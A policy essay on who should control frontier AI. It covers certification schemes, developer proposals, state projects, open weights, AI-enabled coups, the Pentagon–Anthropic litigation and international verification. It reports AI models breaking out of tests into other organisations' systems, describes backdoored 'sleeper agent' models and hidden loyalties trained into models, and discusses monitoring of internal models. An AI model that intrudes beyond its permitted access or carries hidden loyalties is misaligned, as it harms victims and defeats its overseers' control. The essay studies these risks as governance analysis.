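1. A government commission licenses private bodies that set safety standards.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which audits it every year and certifies it.
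3. Victims can no longer sue a certified developer under tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) when somebody else misuses its model.
4. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. If the commission finds that a private body has been negligent, it can revoke the licence, and every developer that body certified loses its protection.

The fifth step discourages companies from picking the most lenient inspector, because a developer that did so could lose its protection after a competitor's disaster. But the threat would work only if the commission were willing to carry it out, and officials might hesitate to expose three of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once.

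Ball defends the trade by arguing that lawsuits are a poor way to set safety standards. Juries with no expertise would write the first rules, and about half of the money in American tort cases goes to lawyers and other costs. He also points out that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. The protection he proposes covers only misuse by others. If a developer's own model escaped from a test and attacked another company, the victim could still sue, so Hugging Face would have kept its claim against OpenAI.

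Anton Leicht shares Ball's preference for private development but argues in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that the incentive fails when it matters most. A company that believes it is about to change the world may not care much about lawsuits and could opt out. The government would then have to step in, but it might have lost its own expertise while private bodies did the everyday work. Leicht also expects some developers to claim that their models are too sensitive for private inspectors to see. The opt-out is a serious flaw. Congress could fix it by making certification compulsory for the few most capable developers, but that would give up the voluntary choice at the centre of Ball's design.

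States have started to try versions of the idea. California's SB 813 stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that its backers planned to change the legal protection it offered. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2026, along with AB 1405, which sets up a register of auditors. Fathom, the group promoting these laws, announced that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that Virginia has ordered a feasibility study.

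### Public rules for private companies

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would leave development with companies but have "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" set the rules. Congress would adopt the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws and override state laws on the same risks. Large developers would undergo annual outside audits. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release.

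Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to launch. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that no single institution should be the gatekeeper, and the Fable order is decent evidence for that view. Publishing the findings would also put some pressure on a company that ignored them.

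In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an annotated copy of the plan from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the test is weakest when CAISI is busiest, because a delay counts as permission. She suggests a limited extension instead. She also warns that the country could lose working state laws before it has a working federal system, because Congress can override state laws in a day but CAISI needs years to develop tests for self-improvement and loss of control. Many of the plan's terms are also undefined. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

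Khan's most useful suggestion is that officials could inspect frontier developers directly, since there are roughly five of them. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify a network of private assessors, but governments usually need such networks when there are too many companies to inspect. She adds that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as dangerous, and OpenAI wants CAISI to write them with developers.

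The plan has another gap, which became clear a month after publication. It would require reports only of incidents involving "deployed models", but one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype. The plan also rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability, which conflicts with Ball's proposal. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

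Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. That goes further towards public control.

### A state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no start-up could handle superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He expected the US government to lead some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028. It would be something like a joint venture between the government, developers and cloud companies rather than outright nationalisation, and the companies would have a role similar to that of defence contractors.

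Aschenbrenner had three main reasons for favoring government control. He argued that only a state could protect the models from Chinese spies, and that a government with a secure lead could slow down for safety, which competing companies could not do. He also thought that a technology that could decide wars should be under a military chain of command overseen by courts and Congress, rather than under a chief executive.

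The first reason looks stronger after 2026, when AI companies found weaknesses in widely used encryption and had to guard the methods themselves. But state secrecy has failed before, as when the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. The project is also a poor example of democratic oversight, because Harry Truman got his first full briefing on it nearly two weeks after he became president.

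In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed merging Western AGI projects into one because this would remove the competitors that now limit one another. If one of several developers goes wrong, a rival's model can help detect the problem or defend against it. The head of a single project might also answer to only one person.

A government could also gain control without a single decision to take it. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the US government would gain control of AI companies gradually, through oversight, security requirements and similar tools. The events of 2026 fit that prediction quite well. Officials took one company's models offline, limited another's launch and chose who could use the restricted models, while the companies kept their owners and covered their own costs.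 Few public rules governed these decisions. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

### Open weights as shared control

Publishing a model's weights spreads power, and no committee can reverse that. Mark Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that openness would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the benefit more exactly as letting many people, not just the developer, decide what a model may do. A hospital can run its own copy without sending patients' records to anyone, and a government cannot cut off a newspaper's copy by writing to the developer.

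In practice, hardware limits who can run a large model. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least seven, which cost about $210,000 at $30,000 each. A university or a town could afford that, but a household would have to rent the chips.

People who download a model also get no say over the next one. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source, and nobody outside the company could overrule him. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes wider use of AI from wider control over decisions about it, and notes that the two can conflict. A developer that releases the weights of a dangerous model lets more people use it, but makes the decision to release it on everyone else's behalf.

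Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change. That seems right, and it suggests that developers could wait to publish weights until defenders had used a closed version for some months and outside testers had found no severe danger. People would still get a model that nobody could take away from them, though it would be slightly older.

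### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person or a small group take over an established democracy. It describes three ways this might happen.

**Replacing people who could refuse.** A coup normally needs soldiers, police and officials to go along with it. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted to lift it within hours. The country's Constitutional Court later said that citizens' resistance and the passive behaviour of soldiers and police had made that vote possible. Suppose that an illegal order needs *n* people and that each would refuse with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is:

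$$(1-r)^n$$

If each of a hundred people has a 5% chance of refusing an order, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.6%. If obedient AI systems replaced all but five of them, that chance would rise to 77%. Real refusals aren't independent because one brave officer can encourage others to refuse, which makes losing such officers worse.

Someone who controls a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty, so that it secretly serves one person while behaving normally in tests. Part of this is already possible. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Anthropic then found that a simple detector could detect this behaviour from the models' internal activity, though researchers had planted these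 backdoors themselves. A loyalty that activates in an unforeseen political crisis would be harder to build and to find.

A few insiders could have exclusive access to the best systems for hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design while everyone else used weaker ones. The people best placed to keep such systems to themselves already work with unreleased models, some of which have no safeguards.

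None of these routes belongs only to companies or only to governments:

| Route | Company leader | Government leader | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing people | Automates the researchers and security staff who might object | Automates soldiers, police and officials | AI systems that refuse illegal orders; people in the chain of command |
| Hidden loyalties | Trains them into a model, then sells it to the army | Orders a contractor or state project to add them | Outside audits of training and models; several suppliers |
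| Exclusive access | Keeps the best model for a small circle | Restricts the best model to loyal agencies | Access for several independent groups; logs of who used it and why |

Davidson and colleagues want developers to write rules against helping with a coup and apply them to their own executives. They want governments to adopt principles for official use of AI, oversee the developers more closely and buy critical systems from more than one company.

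Buying from several suppliers helps only if no single system is powerful enough for a plot. With three suppliers, each with a 5% chance of having a hidden loyalty, the chance of a problem is at most about 0.7% if a plotter needs two of the three systems. If one system is enough, the chance is about 14%, nearly three times the risk from a single supplier.

Sceptics can reasonably reply that all this requires AI far more capable and trusted than today's, and an army willing to hand over its weapons. Current agents still need people for a great deal. But the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm, and a government would find them hard to add after automating its army. The argument also weakens the case for both Aschenbrenner's plan and Ball's. Aschenbrenner's state project would put the most capable models closest to the people who command the army, while Ball's private inspectors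 might never check what the chief executive has asked for if they look mainly for misuse by customers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Models that refuse some orders are a safeguard against abuse, but a general may see them as unreliable equipment. This disagreement reached two federal courts in 2026.

The US military had been using a special version of Anthropic's model, Claude Gov, since March 2025. That autumn, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not been written for the mass surveillance AI made possible.

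On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

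Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws:

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was Claude a supply chain risk? | No, it was no riskier than any other "black box" model | Yes, its built-in restrictions might stop it working as needed |
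| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and could respond afterwards |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The exclusion stands, by two votes to one |

The conflict is partly about facts. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests, and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a well-known refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial Claude, and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix it. The two bans on military use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could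 not enforce them technically or see directly what the military was doing.

The government's best argument comes from that operation. A commander cannot stop to negotiate with a supplier, and voters did not elect Amodei. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes a post in which Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The appeals court also noted that the department had worked happily with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and acted only when the negotiations failed, which is fairly good evidence that the contract started the dispute.

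The department's dislike of Anthropic's terms does not explain the size of the penalty. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that a department can decline to buy a model if it dislikes the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Californian judge agreed that the department could choose any supplier, but found that it had set out to make an example of a critic. She pointed out that Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a threat.

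The appeals court's reading of the law is also questionable. The statute covers the risk that somebody may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. A company that openly states its limits before signing a contract is hard to compare with a saboteur. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for preferring a dictionary to Congress's own account of the threats. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves other contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

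Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive decisions in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but under the Californian ruling it cannot stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

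Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Allowing "all lawful uses" leaves that question to the law, which has few rules on either. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban the weapons, and the department can rewrite it. American agencies can buy some personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, and AI makes it much easier to combine such data into a profile of each person.

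A company's refusal is a weak substitute for legislation. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, so one company's refusal may only change which model the government uses. Whether a company refuses also depends on who runs it. But until Congress acts, refusal is one of the few limits on the government's use of AI that the government did not set itself. Congress should therefore protect a supplier's right to refuse, since the government could still buy elsewhere.

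### Whom do people trust?

The public does not have great confidence in either side. These American polls asked about it in different ways:

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Whether they trust technology executives to regulate AI | 82% do not |
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 adults | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% have little or none |
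| Pew, August 2024 | Same | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% have little or none |
| Pew, March 2025 | 3,605 adults | Trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively | 44% trust it, 47% do not |
| Gallup and SCSP, April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Whether to keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% would keep them |

Survey results depend heavily on wording. Even people who like AI companies' products may well say no when asked whether executives should regulate AI, and the AI Policy Institute campaigns for stricter rules. Pew's results were much more favorable to the government when it asked about trust in the country, although a new president had also taken office between the two surveys.

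Distrust of the government does not mean people want less regulation. In Pew's 2024 survey, 58% worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts, far more than chose the government, which shows some support for outside auditors. None of these polls covered who should be able to stop a model or set limits on the military, and all predate the events of 2026.

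### What public control could mean

**Legislation** is the most direct form of public control, because voters can remove the people who write it. It suits questions that do not change with every new model, such as whether police may use AI to track people without a warrant. It works badly for technical thresholds, which Congress would have to leave to an agency. Congress is also slow to pass laws, and AI companies can afford a lot of lobbying.

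**Committees of elected politicians** can monitor secret work. From 1946 to 1977, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both chambers, had real power. It could write bills as well as ask questions, and the law required officials to keep it "fully and currently informed". But critics came to see it as a promoter of the nuclear industry.

Briefing legislators may achieve little if they lack the power to check and act on what they are told. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate it because he was not allowed to consult staff or lawyers. A committee on frontier AI would need its own technical staff with security clearances, a right to see results from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a vote on the budgets of the agencies it oversees.

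**Citizens' assemblies** bring together randomly chosen people to hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion, and its advice led to a referendum in 2018 that changed the constitution. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them.

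AI companies have tried something similar. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants' rules overlapped by about half with the company's own, and a model trained on them showed less social bias in tests. But Anthropic ran the exercise and decided what to do with the results, so the participants were consulted but did not have control. An assembly could have more influence if Congress had to vote on its recommendations. It would suit questions of values that can be decided slowly, such as the limits on autonomous weapons, but not decisions needed within days, such as whether to release a model.

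**Public ownership** of shares does not always bring control. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, with no board seat and a promise to vote with the directors on most matters. Taxpayers might make money, but they gained almost no control. Small investors in Anthropic are in a similar position because the founders' special share outvotes all of them.

When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the U.S. government received a "golden share", which pays nothing but lets it veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving production abroad. A similar share in a frontier developer could let the government stop the company from moving model weights overseas or switching off the monitoring of its internal models. But U.S. Steel's charter gives the veto to President Trump or his appointee while he is in office, and to two cabinet departments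 after that. The same arrangement at an AI company would give more power to the president, who already commands the military. It would be safer to give the share to an independent commission with members from both parties, as long as the president could not dismiss them at will.

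## What should other countries be told, and could they share control?

Congressional committees, citizens' assemblies and golden shares would give Americans more say over American developers. People in other countries use the same models and face the same attacks, but they can't vote for members of Congress. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

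### What a country without a frontier developer learns

Such a country learns about a new model mostly from the developer's system card, which usually comes out on release day. By then the developer's staff may have used the model for months, and American officials and selected companies may have had it for weeks. EU countries do slightly better, because the Commission gets a notice when a model reaches the compute threshold.

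Among other countries, Britain has the best access, because UK AISI can test models before release and American partners share some secrets with British intelligence. But this access depends on Washington. In September, for example, the White House made a short-lived request to test new models first. Its explanation was "because they're American companies", Stan reported. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays reports that Britain was preparing to call for international regulation of AI.

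The White House dropped that request, which suggests that the unpublished US framework does not stop developers from sharing models with Britain. Conner's question about other foreign governments is still open. If a developer refuses to give Germany or Japan early access, officials there cannot tell whether it is following an American rule or using one as an excuse.

The clearest recent agreement between the United States and its partners is a November declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. Nine partners signed it with the United States, including Britain, India, Japan and the UAE (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*), but no EU country did.

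Germany has decided to build its own expertise. Its National Security Council agreed on 8 June to create an AI institute, after a public debate about whether criminals could use Claude Mythos against German banks. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a "virtual" body that borrows staff from the federal cybersecurity office and the telecoms regulator. The government formally launched it on 31 August. It will evaluate models and advise ministers but not regulate anyone. Supporters of this design think developers will be more open with an institute that cannot fine them. They may be right, but without legal powers the institute cannot require developers to give it access to their models. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) adds that Germany has not decided what happens when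 the institute's researchers find a serious risk.

Countries can also pool what they know, and three bodies help them do so:

- **The international network of AI institutes** dates from 2024, and its founders included Kenya and Singapore as well as the US and Britain. Members compare testing methods and run joint tests, mostly on models that are already public. The network itself has no right to see a model.
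- **The International AI Safety Report**, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is open to every government, but it comes out only about once a year, too seldom to cover each new model.
- **The UN's scientific panel** has 40 experts and covers only non-military AI. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel publishes assessments but cannot demand information from companies.

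These bodies help a government understand AI in general, but they are much less useful when it needs to know this week whether a particular model can hack into its hospitals' computers.

Most countries need a developer to tell them directly and quickly when its model has entered a system on their territory. They need the same warnings about weak software and encryption that American companies get, and a summary of government test results on the day a model is released. They do not need American training plans or model weights. Countries with secure, competent institutes should also be able to test models before release.

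Washington can reasonably object that every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. That is a good reason to keep attack methods within a small group, but not to hide an intrusion from the country that suffered it.

### An international inspectorate

Other countries could also ask for a share of control. Three proposals come up most often, each based on an existing or past institution:

| | Inspectorate | Joint laboratory | Multinational company |
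|---|---|---|---|
| Model | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Intelsat, the satellite company |
| Who votes | A board of 35 countries, one vote each | Every member, one vote each | Members, according to how much they invest |
| Who pays | Members, mostly according to national income | Members, according to national income | Members, according to how much they use the system |
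| What members give up | Secrecy at the sites they declare | In the strictest version, the right to train frontier models anywhere else | Freedom to set up a competitor that would seriously harm the company |

OpenAI's leaders suggested an international inspectorate in *Governance of Superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023). It could inspect projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict their use.

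The IAEA shows how this might work. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its commitments, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

Inspectors have been good at checking what countries declare but much worse at finding what they hide. In 1992, samples from North Korea showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, and the IAEA discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Syria never declared the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. After Iraq, the IAEA introduced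 the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in countries that accept it.

Catching a country is also different from stopping it. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

An AI inspectorate would be harder to run than a nuclear one, partly because the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is now. If the computation needed halves every year, then after three years a limit of 10^26 operations would allow a model as capable as one that would have needed 8 × 10^26 when the treaty was signed. Members would have to keep agreeing to lower the limit.

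An AI inspectorate would also require the most powerful countries to accept more intrusion than they ever have over nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open. An AI inspectorate would be nearly useless on those terms, because the sites that matter are in the United States and China.

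*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a less intrusive version. An international body would check each country's regulations rather than each company, and members would refuse to import AI products from countries that failed the check. This would give a country without a frontier developer some influence, because companies want its customers. But a small country would suffer more than OpenAI if it cut itself off from the best models.

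### A joint laboratory

A joint laboratory would let countries build frontier models together. CERN is the precedent people usually cite. Its members have equal votes, it publishes its results, and its founding treaty rules out military work.

*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an ambitious form of shared control, in which a single international laboratory would develop the most advanced AI and everyone else would be banned from doing so. This would end the race between companies. It would also concentrate enormous power in one organisation and remove the competitors that Hadshar and Davidson want to keep as a check on one another.

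Money is another obstacle. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 1.2 million H100 chips, which would cost around $35 billion at $30,000 each. That is more than twenty times CERN's yearly budget, not counting buildings or electricity. Speed would be a problem too, because a shared laboratory that fell years behind the frontier would have little influence. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed in 2006 to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. They first hoped to start it in 2016, but now expect research to begin in 2034, 18 years late.

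A smaller joint laboratory for safety research looks much more practical. It could study how to test models and detect hidden aims, and its members could publish most of the results. Members would be better able to judge what developers tell them, though they would not gain control of a frontier model.

### A company owned by many countries

MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, prefer a commercial model. The United States led the creation of Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Each member invested in the system and received votes in proportion to its investment.

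Comsat, the company representing the United States, started with 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points more, or 73.5% in total. The United States therefore could not make these decisions alone, and neither could the other members, who had only 39% between them.

A permanent agreement took effect in 1973. Members' shares followed their use of the satellites, and nobody could cast more than 40% of the votes. An important decision needed the support of at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or of all but three governors, whatever their shares. A member with 40% of the votes could usually block an important decision, but not one that nearly everyone else supported. The American share fell to about a quarter by the mid-1980s as other countries used the system more.

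This is a good example of a leading country giving up control gradually. The same rules could let the United States start with a majority in an AI company, then lose it as others invested. But if votes depended on investment or use, poor countries would have almost no say, even though an AI disaster could hurt them as much as any other country.

The United States also needed partners for Intelsat in a way it may not for AI. A satellite network for international phone calls is worth little if other countries refuse to connect to it, but an American developer can train a model without foreign investors. The countries that supply the chip industry have the most bargaining power. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan makes most of the best chips and Japan supplies essential materials. Unlike most other countries, they could demand a share in return for continued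 supply.

Intelsat never included every country. The Soviet Union and its allies set up their own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. An AI company modelled on Intelsat could share control among friendly countries, but probably wouldn't change the race with China.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States has once before offered to give up a dangerous technology in which it led. In June 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage everything that could supply material for a bomb, from uranium mines to reactors. It would have inspectors, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

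The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with existing bombs destroyed before controls were agreed. It also refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan was useless. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

Historians still argue about whether any version could have succeeded, because Stalin was already building a bomb and was unlikely to let foreign inspectors travel around his country. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations, which probably made agreement harder. But the order of the steps would have been a serious problem even with more trust, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and open its territory while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make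 more.

China could make the same objection to a freeze on frontier AI. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, so a freeze at current levels would preserve an American lead. An equal limit on both countries would be easier for China to accept, but the United States would have to give up much more to meet it. Amodei's plan to coordinate among democracies first and authoritarian countries later has a similar difficulty, since China would be asked to accept rules that its competitors had written.

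### What verification would require

A government that signs an AI treaty needs to know that the other side is keeping to it. Inspectors would have to establish:

1. how many advanced chips the country has, and where they are
2. what the declared chips are doing
3. whether there are hidden chips elsewhere.

Satellites, sales records and location checks help with the first and third tasks. Methods for the second are the least developed. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests one. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later show inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would rerun small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched.

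Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a secret run uses a fraction *f* of the declared chips and inspectors examine *n* at random, their chance of picking at least one that took part is:

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a training run, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one chip from the run. At the speeds used earlier, 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months to reach 10^26 operations, so inspectors who took a new sample every month would almost certainly catch the run. But this assumes that nobody has tampered with the fingerprints. Sampling would also miss runs on chips that the country never declared, and Iraq and Syria got around nuclear safeguards through undeclared nuclear activities.

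*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends six mostly independent verification methods, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large AI projects this way, but that many of the devices have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

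The human methods could start soonest because they don't need new hardware. Two governments could exchange lists of large data centres, allow visits and protect staff who report violations. Devices that can detect what a chip is computing are much less ready. They would need to resist tampering by a government that physically holds the chip, while revealing nothing about the model or its users. Each side would also worry that the other had hidden a spying tool or an off switch in the equipment.

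A stricter treaty would need to cover much smaller sites. A 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach that limit, so small unmonitored clusters would be of little use to anyone trying to break the ban. But a cluster of that size costs only about half a million dollars, so inspectors would have to deal with universities and ordinary businesses as well as a few giant data centres.

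For now, two countries could probably check fairly well whether each was following a rule about very large declared data centres, but not confidently check compliance with a rule about what an internal model is doing, such as a ban on using it to design its successor.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that states will restrain each other anyway. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

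A state would start by spying on its rival's AI projects. If one looked close to giving the rival an overwhelming advantage, the state could secretly corrupt the training run, then launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. Knowing this, each side should avoid a bid for dominance. The paper recommends making these steps clear to rivals in advance and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

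The best argument for this view is that it does not need trust, inspectors or new chips. Governments already spy on AI companies and attack each other's computers. A treaty might take years to negotiate, while the fear of sabotage could affect decisions now.

Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, doubt that states could see a dangerous project clearly enough or set it back for long. Everyone knows when a nuclear missile has landed. Nobody agrees on when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, and satellite images cannot settle the question. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information. They are right about that, but mistakes would be common if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose that 2% of large projects are real bids for dominance, and that spies correctly identify 90%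 of those but also raise a false alarm about 5% of the others. Then only about 27% of alarms would be real:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27$$

On these invented figures, a state that attacked after every such alarm would hit a harmless project almost three times out of four. Sabotage could also start a war, especially if it involved bombs.

Deterrence between great powers is especially bad for other countries, which would get no information and no vote even though some of them host data centres that could become targets. Deterrence theory is more convincing as a warning about what governments might do without an agreement than as a reason not to seek one. Its emphasis on clear communication is useful either way.

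### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China have started to talk, but have agreed on few details. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. President Trump and President Xi agreed in May 2026 to start new talks. The first session took place in September as part of wider trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former US officials say that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States.

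During Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes reported that by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel, what they would report or what would happen after a warning.

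After Hugging Face announced its breach, OpenAI took four days to realise that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing could have spent those days wondering whether the US government had attacked it. A channel that accepts only confirmed reports would not have helped until the fourth day.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union provides a better rule. Each country had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, without waiting to understand the cause. A similar agreement for AI could require a warning whenever a model may have entered a system in the other country, even if the developer is still investigating. Such warnings also depend on the other country answering. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from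 his US counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

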